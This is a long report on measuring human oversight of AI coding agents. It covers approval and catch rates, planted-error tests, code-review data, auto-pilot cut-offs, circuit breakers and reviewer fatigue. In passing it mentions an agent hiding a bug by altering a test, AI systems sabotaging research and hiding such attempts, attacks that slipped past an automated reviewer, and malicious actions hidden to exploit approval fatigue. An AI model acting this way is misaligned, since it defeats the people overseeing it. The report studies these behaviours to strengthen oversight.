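Keeping the errors rare is harder, because the experiment then needs many more actions. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 65% would take about 170 planted errors in each group, by a standard calculation that treats each error as independent. With one planted error in every 200 actions, each group would have to supervise about 34,000 actions. That number would be hard for a university laboratory to reach, but a company whose engineers use agents every day could reach it within weeks. To make the result credible, an outside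 group should choose the errors and publish the findings regardless of which arrangement does best.

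## What the measures of supervision show and miss

Few organisations can run a trial in which they know exactly which of an agent's actions are wrong. Most rely on figures the product already collects, such as how many permission prompts users approve or how often they stop the agent. Most of these figures record what users did but not whether it prevented any harm.

### Opportunity, activity and effect

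It helps to measure three things separately: whether a person could have stepped in (opportunity), what the person did (activity), and whether this stopped bad actions and let good ones through (effect). A person may have the chance to stop an agent and not take it, or may step in without stopping anything dangerous.

| Measure | Formula | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions with human involvement | Actions in which a person took part ÷ all actions | Opportunity |
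| Share of sessions on full auto-approve | Sessions in which no action needed a person's approval ÷ all sessions | Opportunity |
| Approval rate | Prompts approved ÷ prompts answered | Activity |
| Interrupt rate | Turns in which the user stopped the agent ÷ all turns | Activity |
| Interventions per session | Times a person stepped in ÷ sessions | Activity |
| Time per decision | Total time between prompt and answer ÷ prompts answered | Activity |
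| Override rate | Agent decisions that a person changed or reversed ÷ agent decisions that a person reviewed | Activity |
| Share of agent-written changes reviewed by a person | Agent-written changes with a human review ÷ all agent-written changes | Activity |
| Catch rate | Dangerous or wrong actions stopped ÷ dangerous or wrong actions reviewed | Effect |
| False alarm rate | Safe actions refused ÷ safe actions reviewed | Effect |

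Measures of effect are the hardest to collect, because somebody has to know which actions were dangerous. The other measures need only a log, but they depend heavily on what is counted. For example, Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls on its public API came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard. Restricted permissions counted as a safeguard, so the 80% could include calls with no human involvement.

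Counting actions also gives long tasks more weight than short ones. Suppose a person supervises nine tasks of ten actions each, and an agent completes a tenth task of 910 actions alone. The person takes part in 90% of the tasks but only 9% of the actions.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent requests permission for 1,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. Two reviewers each refuse 30 requests, and a third approves every request without reading it.

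| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Safe actions refused | 21 of 990 | 29 of 990 | 0 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 2.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Decisions that were right | 97.8% | 96.2% | 99% |

The first two people have the same approval rate, although one stops nine times as many dangerous actions. The share of correct decisions is even more misleading, since the person who reads nothing scores highest on it.

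The reason is that dangerous actions are rare. If *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

approval rate = 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*

When *d* is 1%, raising the catch rate from 0% to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. Refusing ten more harmless requests in every 1,000 would lower it by the same amount.

An approval rate limits how high the catch rate can be. Someone who refuses 30 of 1,000 requests can't have caught more than 30 dangerous actions, so if 100 of the requests were dangerous, the catch rate is at most 30%. A very high approval rate therefore proves that oversight is poor only if dangerous actions outnumber refusals. With coding agents, dangerous actions are probably much rarer than refusals.

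Companies draw opposite conclusions from similar approval rates. Anthropic took its users' 97% rate as a sign that many of them approve reflexively. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99%, which Trębacz and colleagues present as a sign that it seldom gets in the way. Both conclusions may be right, but each depends on a catch rate that the company also measured. From the approval rates alone, a reader could just as well conclude that OpenAI's reviewer was less thorough than Anthropic's users.

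The approval rate also depends on which actions produce a prompt. OpenAI's figure rises to 99.93% if it counts actions that stay inside the sandbox as approved. Human users change which actions count toward their own rate when they write allow-rules, because the actions those rules cover no longer produce a prompt. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

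A change in the approval rate over time means little unless the allow-rules stayed the same. Suppose the careful reviewer writes an allow-rule that covers 600 of the harmless actions. She now answers 400 prompts and refuses the same 30, so her approval rate falls from 97% to 92.5% although she is no more careful than before. If the rule also covers the 30 actions she used to refuse, she sees 370 prompts and approves them all. Her approval rate rises to 100%, and nine dangerous actions she would have stopped go ahead.

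### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects in an agent's code and distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked, which they rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what an observer could see them do, such as reading code, running extra tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

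When people missed a defect, they were usually confident in the code and had usually done some extra checking, but most never produced evidence that could have revealed the problem. In an earlier set of interviews, one person described long exchanges with an agent that would make the user look very active in a log, but consisted mostly of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

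Careful checking can also leave almost no trace. A person who reads a function line by line, or works out what it would do with an unusual input, may not type anything for minutes. In the experiment, participants spent a larger share of the task not typing when they fixed the defect than when they missed it, while their typing speed and cursor movements were about the same. But a pause in typing doesn't prove that someone is reading carefully. One interviewee, for example, watched YouTube while the agent worked.

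Eye movements and heart rate were no more useful. The most useful self-report was people's rating of how thoroughly they had checked, which averaged 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Among the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the rating averaged 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. However, people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones. A developer could therefore use the rating to notice when she was less thorough than usual, but her manager couldn't use it to compare her with a colleague.

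Time per decision has similar problems. Yu and colleagues found that as people reviewed more agent-written code, the delay before a review grew about 3.5-fold, while they made fewer comments on specific lines. They attribute this to the code waiting longer in a queue and being read for less time. If they are right, reviewers checked the code less even though the delay was longer.

Average response times can mislead. If someone answers 99 prompts in four seconds each and leaves one open for an hour over lunch, her average is about 40 seconds. The median, four seconds, describes her much better. Short times are also more informative than long ones, since nobody can read 200 changed lines in four seconds, but someone who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else.

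### Planted-error tests

The most direct way to measure effect is to put known errors in front of people and count how many they stop. There are several ways to insert them:

- Change what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did with the text of a permission prompt.
- Put a defect into finished work, as Dissanayake's team did.
- Change an AI's recommendation from right to wrong, as Bono did with the phishing agent's verdicts.
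- Instruct an agent to misbehave in a copy of the real working environment, and see whether the organisation's safeguards catch it.

The catch rate is the number of planted errors that reviewers stop divided by the number they see. The false alarm rate is the share of safe actions they stop, measured on a second set of cases that an expert has confirmed to be safe. If only the catch rate were measured, a reviewer who refused every request would get a perfect score. If a reviewer refuses 5% of requests at random, both rates will be about 5%, so the gap between them shows whether a reviewer can tell bad actions from good ones. In the worked example, the gap is 88 points for the careful reviewer and 7 for the careless one.

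A catch rate always depends on the errors that the tester chose. Claude Code's automated reviewer is a good example, because several groups have tested it:

| Test cases | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 94% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 89% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted (Anthropic) | 83% |
| 24 actions outside limits that the user had not stated (Yang and colleagues) | 46% |

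Anthropic updated the reviewer between some of these tests, which may explain part of the variation. But Anthropic ran the first and third tests on the same version, and the reviewer's miss rate was three times as high on the real cases as on the synthetic ones. Errors invented for a test are likely to be more obvious than errors an agent makes while trying to be helpful.

The rarity of real errors is harder to imitate. Four of the six tasks in Dissanayake's experiment started with faulty code, while a real user may approve hundreds of safe actions between dangerous ones. Frequent errors give people more reason to look for them. Making planted errors as rare as real ones would solve this but leave very few to count. A developer who sees one planted error a week needs about five months to see 20, and even if she catches them all, her true miss rate for such errors could be as high as 14% (the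 upper 95% confidence limit). Planted errors are therefore much better for measuring a whole department than an individual.

People may also change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. One participant in Dissanayake's study saw that one of the first three solutions had failed, suspected a "trap" and checked the later ones more thoroughly. Anthropic reduced this risk by not telling its testers which behaviour mattered. An employer that plants errors without telling anyone would see more natural behaviour, but staff would have good reason to resent it when they found out.

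The problem mostly disappears if the employer keeps planting errors and they look just like real ones. Staff who know that any prompt might be a test will treat every prompt with the same extra care, so they will catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones. The measured rate becomes misleading again if staff learn to recognise the planted errors, or if the employer ends the tests but keeps quoting the result.

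### Public data on who reviews agents' code

Most records of human oversight are private. The main exception is code review on GitHub, a website where developers share software. A developer or an agent submits a proposed change (a pull request), others can comment on it, and somebody merges it into the project or closes it. Researchers can see who commented and when, but not how carefully anyone read the code.

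*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed pull requests from projects bookmarked by at least 100 users. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects that contained agent-written code, with data through February 2026. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an online index still in development, has more recent figures from a much smaller sample.

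| | Pull requests | Date of data | Share with human participation or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all agent-written | 33,596 | Dataset released in 2025 | 15.9% |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both agent-written and human-written code | 9,616 by agents and 5,574 by people | Dataset released in 2025 | 30.1% for agents, 30.8% for people |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged ones from 2,860 projects | February 2026 | About 88% for agents, 86% for people |
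| Amplifying | 268 merged ones by agents | 16 July to 14 August 2026 | 45.5% |

The range from 16% to 88% mostly reflects differences in definition. Duma's two rows come from the same dataset, but the share nearly doubles when the second row includes only projects that also have human-written code in the sample. In those projects, people took part about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code. The 15.9% therefore seems to reflect where people use agents at least as much as how they treat agents' work.

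Duma and colleagues could count only review that left a record. Code that a maintainer read line by line and merged without comment counted as having no review, while code she marked "lgtm" ("looks good to me") without reading counted as having human review. In the projects with both agent-written and human-written code, 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on people's work. Such an instruction might follow a careful reading or just a glance at a failed test.

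Agarwal and colleagues found that people merged more than half of agent-written pull requests without human review in May 2025, but only about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written code. The typical time before merging an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, compared with about eight hours for human-written code. Projects that skipped some reviews seemed to choose which ones, since they merged without review 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. This is a sensible way to save effort, but an agent can hide a bug by changing a test, as the shop owner's agent did.

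Whether these reviews were independent depends on who counts as the author. Averaged across projects over the whole period, reviews divided as follows:

| Who reviewed the change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it or ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| Someone else | 25.4% | 48.0% |

If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written changes had an independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent counts only as a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the figure drops to 25.4%. The second way of counting seems better for judging oversight, because the person who ran the agent wants the task finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it. But it leaves out reviews in which that person reads the agent's code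 as critically as an outsider would.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that their trend runs opposite to Yu's finding that individual reviewers became more lenient. Both can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured how many changes get a review, while Yu measured how individual reviewers behave. More projects could be reviewing agents' code while each reviewer gradually looks less closely. The leniency also seems modest. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of habituation among code reviewers, found a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, and only 65% of reviewers moved towards approving more.

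Amplifying's 45.5% and Agarwal's 88% come from different projects, so the gap between them doesn't show that the rate fell. Amplifying's figure also has a sampling error of about six points either way. Its rates for individual agents range from 79.5% for GitHub Copilot to 13.3% for ZCode, with OpenAI's Codex at 32%, but a published rate may be based on as few as ten qualifying pull requests.

None of these figures shows whether the reviews found anything. The revert rate, the share of merged changes that someone later undoes, is a rough measure of the reviews' effect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests submitted by five agents and a comparison group of people from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's changes, about half the rate for human-written ones. Copilot's changes received the most human reviews and requests for corrections, perhaps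 because people checked them more carefully or because they needed more correcting. A revert also requires someone to notice the problem, so a project whose developers never look at its code will have a low revert rate.

### Measures proposed for AI research

AI companies increasingly use agents to develop their next models, and an uncaught mistake in that work could affect every later product. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of this trend, several of which concern oversight. They distinguish how much oversight an organisation needs, how much it can provide and how much it actually provides. They are most concerned with the "oversight gap" between the oversight needed and the oversight actually provided.

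This adds something that the ten measures above leave out. A company could keep its catch rate steady and still let through ten times as many errors because its agents did ten times as much work. Six of the proposals are especially relevant:

- Permission lists would record what AI systems may do and what approval each action needs. They are fairly easy to compile, but they describe policy and not practice, and an approval may be perfunctory.
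- Surveys would ask how far AI influenced major decisions, such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it. Researchers may prefer to play down the AI's part.
- Time tracking would use software to classify what researchers do on their screens, including how long they spend reviewing AI output. It can't measure mental effort, and it raises obvious privacy concerns.
- Retrospectives would compare how many defects turn up in AI-generated work after different levels of human review.
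- Incident counts would record real attempts by AI systems to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. A system that hides its attempts well would lower the count.
- Red-teaming would instruct an AI system to subvert research in a sealed-off environment and report the share of attempts that the safeguards detect.

Chan and colleagues consider permission lists, surveys and time tracking the easiest measures for companies to start with, but these three show the least about whether oversight works. Retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap itself but take the most effort.

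Retrospectives also need careful design, because reviewers spend more time on risky work. Suppose 20% of risky changes start with a defect, and human review removes half of these defects. Suppose also that 2% of routine changes start with a defect, and nobody reviews them. Afterwards, 10% of the reviewed changes are defective, compared with 2% of the unreviewed ones, so review appears to make code worse. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking randomly selected outputs. For a fair comparison, the company would also have to randomly assign how closely people review some of these outputs.

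Red-teaming is a planted-error test in which testers instruct an agent to misbehave. It shows what the safeguards can catch, but not whether the agent would misbehave without the instruction or whether staff use the safeguards properly day to day. Companies would also collect most of these figures about themselves, and Chan and colleagues want outside organisations to help check them.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

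A measure that describes supervision reasonably well can stop doing so once people's pay or a company's legal position depends on it. People can easily improve their score on any of the ten measures without supervising better.

| Target | A way to meet it without better oversight |
|---|---|
| More actions with human involvement | Add a "Continue" button to harmless steps |
| Fewer sessions on full auto-approve | Leave prompts on, but write an allow-rule that covers almost everything |
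| Lower approval rate | Refuse harmless requests |
| Higher interrupt rate | Stop the agent and restart it with the same instruction |
| More interventions per session | Combine several tasks in one session |
| More time per decision | Leave each prompt open for a while before approving it |
| Higher override rate | Make trivial edits |
| More agent-written changes reviewed | Post "looks good to me" |
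| Higher catch rate | Plant obvious errors, or refuse everything |
| Lower false alarm rate | Approve everything |

Some organisations will want users to interrupt their agents less often. A company that advertises how independently its agent works, for example, could reduce interruptions by making the stop button harder to find.

The catch rate and the false alarm rate are harder to game together than separately, because a reviewer can't do well on both by approving everything or refusing everything. The main remaining weakness is the choice of planted errors. A developer can improve its score by training a reviewer on the test cases, even without intending to cheat.

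The usual remedy is to have someone else withhold some of the test cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against them. Apollo then tested the reviewer on other attacks that Anthropic had not had access to. It caught about half of the attacks it would previously have missed, but missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. This is good evidence that the improvement was real. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure is less reliable because it includes the attacks Anthropic had seen.

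The same approach would work for people. An employer could have an outside firm choose the planted errors and replace them regularly, so that staff couldn't learn to recognize them.

### Which measures to combine

To find out how many dangerous actions an arrangement stops, an organisation needs a measure of opportunity and a measure of effect:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share that reach a reviewer × catch rate

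If half of an agent's dangerous actions reach a reviewer who catches 90% of them, the review stops only 45% of all dangerous actions. Companies that publish a catch rate usually leave out the share of dangerous actions that reach the reviewer. For example, actions that stay inside the sandbox never reach OpenAI's reviewer. Most are surely harmless, but the catch rate doesn't count any that aren't. An organisation could estimate the missing share by planting errors of every kind, including bad edits that produce no prompt, and counting how many reach a reviewer.

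Whether review is worth the effort depends on the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the time per decision. If each of the 1,000 prompts in the worked example takes ten seconds, each reviewer spends about two hours and 47 minutes. The careful reviewer stops one dangerous action for every 19 minutes of work, which is little time to spend if the action would have deleted a customer database. The careless reviewer stops only one in the whole session. Both also delay the agent with more than 20 unnecessary refusals.

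To tell growing carelessness from justified trust, an organisation would have to plant equally difficult errors early and late in people's experience with the agent and compare the catch rates. Anthropic's trial did something similar within single sessions, and a company could do it over months.

Measures of activity are most useful for finding out why a catch rate is low. If reviewers miss errors and answer within two seconds, they probably aren't reading the prompts, and fewer prompts or a different reviewer might help. If they take two minutes and still miss errors, they probably need better information or more expertise. Neither an approval rate nor a catch rate alone can distinguish these cases.

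The shop owner has nobody to plant errors for him, but he can estimate how often he misses something. Once a month he could pick 20 actions at random from the agent's log, including some that went ahead without a prompt, and check what each one did. If he finds two that he would have refused had he understood them, then roughly one in ten of the agent's actions is something he would want to stop but doesn't. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but it would be more informative than his approval rate.

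## Where to draw the line for an unsupervised session

An auto-pilot flag marks a session in which the agent seems to have acted with little or no human checking. Companies could use the flag to warn the user, audit a team or return control to a person, and a mistake does more harm in some of these uses than in others. A user can dismiss a wrong warning in a second, but she will stop reading the warnings if most of them are wrong. In an audit, a false alarm wastes a colleague's time and may make a careful developer look careless. If the flag returns control to a person, the agent stops until somebody responds, so a false alarm delays the work and gives the user another prompt to click through.

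"Autopilot" is also the name of a mode in the command-line version of Copilot in which the agent works by itself. GitHub recommends enabling all permissions for it, because otherwise Copilot automatically refuses any request that needs approval and may not finish the task. A user who chooses this mode at the start may still read every line of the result.

### Published cut-offs

Few companies have published a threshold for calling a session unsupervised, and several of those that have want people to intervene less. Jellyfish Research classes supervision of a turn as low if a person is active for 30% of the time or less, medium for 30% to 50%, and high above that. Only 9% of turns outside the longest tenth have low supervision, but most of the very longest do, so flagging low supervision would mostly flag long turns. Jellyfish compared the bands by lines of code added, which averaged about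 11,800 in long turns with low supervision and about 1,000 in long turns with high supervision. Line counts are a poor measure of safety, since an agent can add thousands of bad lines.

AX Metrics' *Autonomy Score* is the number of agent messages divided by the number of human messages. AX Metrics sets no cut-off for auto-pilot and treats a low score as a possible sign that the developer is micromanaging. Work with no human messages gets no score, so a flag based on this ratio would miss the least supervised work.

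GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how heavily a developer uses sessions with at least ten tools. Scores below 25 are "low", and GitKraken suggests training to raise them. GitKraken calls the ten-tool threshold a heuristic, and its documentation alternates between ten tool calls and ten distinct tools. These are very different thresholds, because an agent can easily make 40 calls with four or five tools. The score compares developers with the heaviest users in their own organisation, so if everyone supervised half as much, the scores might not change.

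VirtusLab's *Agent Autonomy Score* is the share of tasks an agent completes without human intervention, and the company suggests that teams aim for 70% or more. Answering the agent's question counts as an intervention, but VirtusLab warns against penalising checkpoints the team planned.

Other writers worry about too little supervision. *Supervised vs Unsupervised Code*, a blog post about Codex, suggests that fully autonomous agents should produce only 10% to 20% of merged code. TinyFish's *the checkpoint that approves everything* cites guidance from Mavik Labs that agents should refer 10% to 15% of cases to a person. tianpan.co's *Approval fatigue* (2026) treats approvals that always take two seconds, however complex the action, as a sign that nobody is reading. Bhatnagar's *AI Autopilot Risk* (2026) proposes combining response time, acceptance patterns and other signals into one risk score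 that triggers an intervention.

| Source | What it counts | Published number | Evidence for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish Research | Share of turn time with a person active | 30% or less is low | Compared with code output |
| AX Metrics | Agent messages per human message | No cut-off | None given |
| GitKraken | Use of sessions with ten or more tools | Below 25 out of 100 is low | Ten-tool threshold based on usage patterns |
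| VirtusLab | Tasks with no human intervention | Target of 70% or more | None given |
| *Supervised vs Unsupervised Code* | Merged code from fully autonomous agents | Target of 10–20% | None given |
| Mavik Labs, cited by TinyFish | Cases referred to a person | Target of 10–15% | None given |
| tianpan.co | Time per approval | A uniform two seconds | None given |
| Bhatnagar | Several signals combined | No cut-off in the abstract | None in the abstract |

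None of these sources reports testing its number against actual harm, and the EU AI Act doesn't specify a number.

### Limits that return control to the user

Some products set fixed limits on when an agent must stop, but these depend on what the agent does, not on whether anyone is paying attention. Claude Code pauses auto mode and resumes permission prompts when the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. According to Anthropic's user guide, users can't change these limits. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total, which grows through the session until it triggers a pause. Codex has a similar limit, which OpenAI calls a circuit breaker. It interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews of that turn.

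Such limits are useful against an agent that keeps pushing after a refusal, and they seldom trigger by chance. The reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot denied about 1% of requests. If denials were independent, it would deny all of any given three requests about once in a million times. Claude Code's limit of 20 total denials is easier to reach by accident, but at the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, that would take about 5,000 reviewed actions.

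An agent could therefore take thousands of actions while the user sleeps without triggering either limit. The limits also depend on the reviewer recognising the danger. In Yang's tests, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. If it judged each action independently, an agent that attempted three such actions in a row would have about a 10% chance of being blocked all three times and reaching the limit.

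Returning control also requires someone to be there to take it. If Claude Code reaches the limit while running in a mode that can't prompt anyone, the blocked action doesn't go ahead, but Claude keeps working.

The *Soei* proposal (2026) would have an agent earn a level of autonomy for one type of task by passing tests, and lose it automatically if its later results got worse, for example after a model upgrade. This could restore human approval before the agent did any damage, but the proposal leaves many of the pass marks for others to set.

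### Testing a 10% rule

Suppose a company flags every session in which a person approved fewer than 10% of the agent's actions. The rule is easy to apply from a log, and it would identify the sessions with no human involvement. Now suppose two developers each run an agent for 200 actions.

The first developer's agent works in a sandbox, on a copy of the project. She approves eight actions (4%), interrupts three times to correct the agent, and reads the diff before merging anything. The second developer's agent can reach the company's live database. He approves 40 prompts (20%) without reading them, and one of them deletes two years of customer orders.

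The rule flags her session but not his. Changing the percentage doesn't help, because he approved a larger share than she did, so any cut-off high enough to flag him would also flag her.

The percentage also depends on how many harmless actions the agent takes. If a user approves 12 of 100 actions and the agent then reads 50 more files, her share falls from 12% to 8%, although her supervision hasn't changed. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, manual approval would have produced prompts for only 7.2% of actions, so the rule would have flagged even a user who read every prompt.

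At the largest scale, a percentage rule would flag almost everything as unsupervised. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper recommends measuring how reliably the whole system catches problems, accounting for gaps in automated monitoring and for mistakes by both the monitors and the human reviewers.

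Counting decisions would be better than counting approvals. In its study of expertise, Anthropic used a classifier to judge whether the person or Claude made the decisions in a session. Such a classifier would probably give weight to the first developer's three corrections and little to the second developer's 40 clicks. But unless somebody added a measure of risk, it would treat a decision about a button's colour much like one about the customer database.

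### Rebuilding the rule around risk

A better rule would start with what the agent did, and look for serious actions that nobody properly checked. The company would need to answer three questions about each action:

1. Could it do serious harm? An edit to a copy inside a sandbox usually can't. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends sorting actions by fixed rules, because hostile text could persuade a language model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk.
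2. Could someone reverse it before it did harm? If not, the check has to come first. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) suggests comparing the shortest time in which an agent could cause harm with the time it takes to alert someone and stop it. If the agent needs two seconds and the person needs five minutes, watching is no protection.
3. If someone could reverse it, did anyone review the result in time? The company needs a record of this, because people merge many agent-written changes without review, as Amplifying found.

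The rule flags a session if any serious action went without the check it needed. An approval counts only if the person had time to read the request. Two seconds may be enough for a familiar test command but not for a 50-line script. A standing permission counts if it covers one specific command, but not if it covers every command of a certain type. AWS warns that these broader permissions effectively remove human oversight from a whole class of operations.

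| Session | 10% rule | Rebuilt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, 8 of 200 actions approved, result reviewed before merging | Flag | Pass |
| Live database, 40 of 200 actions approved unread, orders deleted | Pass | Flag |
| Overnight run in a sandbox, nothing approved, result reviewed in the morning | Flag | Pass |
| Shop owner's invoice fix, 2 of 15 actions approved, put into use with the diff unread | Pass | Flag |

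This also fits what developers say they want. When Wu and colleagues asked about giving agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned agents that have firm limits, show what they are doing or let the user reverse their actions. One respondent wanted to decide what an agent could access or delete "without having to supervise every action".

The rebuilt rule would produce a list of unchecked actions, which is more useful than a score. The shop owner could see that the agent had changed a test and that nobody had reviewed the change. An auditor could check the same list across a team. A product that returns control could hold the next irreversible action until someone had looked at it.

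The rule has weaknesses. It depends on sorting actions accurately, and Yan's program missed 14% of the tools in forbidden categories. A user can also mark a diff as reviewed without reading it, or read it carefully and misunderstand it. In Wu's survey, developers who found monitoring more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand, and no one could identify them from a log of approvals.

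### How much reviewers agree, and how much they can review

A rule based on risk also works better if people agree on what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model then labelled the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance.

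Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale called Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If reviewers would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed about 71% of the time. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious persona called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did, but the gap between 87 and 45 shows how much the number of flagged sessions could depend on who wrote the risk categories.

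Turan also modelled reviewer fatigue. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, called the capacity. After that, each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until the chance reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, this happens after 65 requests.

| Capacity (requests) | Share of actions referred in the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through in that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
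|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, referring every action to the reviewer is less safe than referring about two-thirds of them, because the extra requests use up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones. This result comes from a model rather than a trial with people, and it follows from the assumption that every request beyond the reviewer's capacity makes their reviewing worse, and that they don't recover after a break. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that measures fatigue in real reviewers.

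The available human evidence supports only part of the model. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. Yan's participants caught no more overreach with ten prompts than with 18. Turan's test set is also unusual because two-thirds of its actions need approval or blocking. In ordinary use most actions are harmless, so referring every action would waste far more attention, and the argument against doing so could be stronger than the table suggests. Neither the 64% nor the 72% is a target for a real team.

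In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25, if the policy refers 88% of harmless actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If it refers 26%, the attack never succeeds until there are about 100. These results also come from a simulation, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

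Organisations should flag overloaded reviewers as well as unsupervised sessions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The report gives no number for the limit, but an organisation could look for its own by planting errors at different workloads and finding where reviewers start to catch a smaller share of them.

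### Why one person's score is too uncertain

Each person sees too few planted errors for an employer to use them to flag individuals as well. Suppose a developer catches 10 of 20. Her measured catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points, and the interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. A colleague who catches 14 of 20 may be no better at catching errors than she is.

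Any pass mark would therefore misjudge many people. If the employer flags everyone who catches fewer than 10 of 20, someone whose true catch rate is 60% has a 13% chance of being flagged, and someone whose true catch rate is 40% has a 24% chance of passing.

Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 385 planted errors. At one a week, one developer would need more than seven years to see that many, and both she and the agent would have changed by then. A department of 20 people, each seeing one a week, would see 400 in 20 weeks. The employer could use the department's result to decide how many prompts its staff can handle, or whether a new display helps, without ranking anyone.

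*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the security conference DEF CON, describes a way to learn more from each approval prompt. Before approving a request, the user types a prediction of what the agent is about to do, and the software compares this with what the agent does. Every prompt then provides some evidence of whether the user understood it. Sabri also counts how often users catch planted misbehaviour and how often they flag clean requests. However, typing a prediction makes people think, so they may be more careful during the test than usual.

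### What would justify a cut-off

To justify a numerical cutoff for unsupervised sessions, a company would have to show that sessions on one side of it cause more harm than similar sessions on the other. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode measured harm in flagged sessions, but it compared two modes rather than different amounts of supervision.

A better study would start with a random sample of all sessions. For each session, the company would record the share of actions approved, the length of the run, the approval speed and the ratio of messages. Outside reviewers who couldn't see those figures would judge whether the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. If 1% of well-supervised sessions and 2% of the others contained such harm, the study would need about 2,300 sessions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would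 have to compare sessions with similar tasks and permissions, since people may supervise dangerous work more closely. The researchers should choose the cut-off using half of the sessions and test it on the other half, because a cut-off chosen to fit one set of data often works less well on another.

Even a flag that predicts harm may not reduce it, because users could ignore the warning. To test whether it does, the company would have to randomly choose some flagged sessions for a warning or an extra review, and compare the harm in those sessions with the harm in the rest.

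The right cut-off would still depend on what a mistake costs. A review is worth doing when

chance of harm × share of harm that the review prevents × cost of the harm > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs £20 and prevents half the harm. If a typical harmful session costs £4,000, the company should review any session with more than a 1% chance of harm. If the agent can reach a database whose loss would cost £400,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%.
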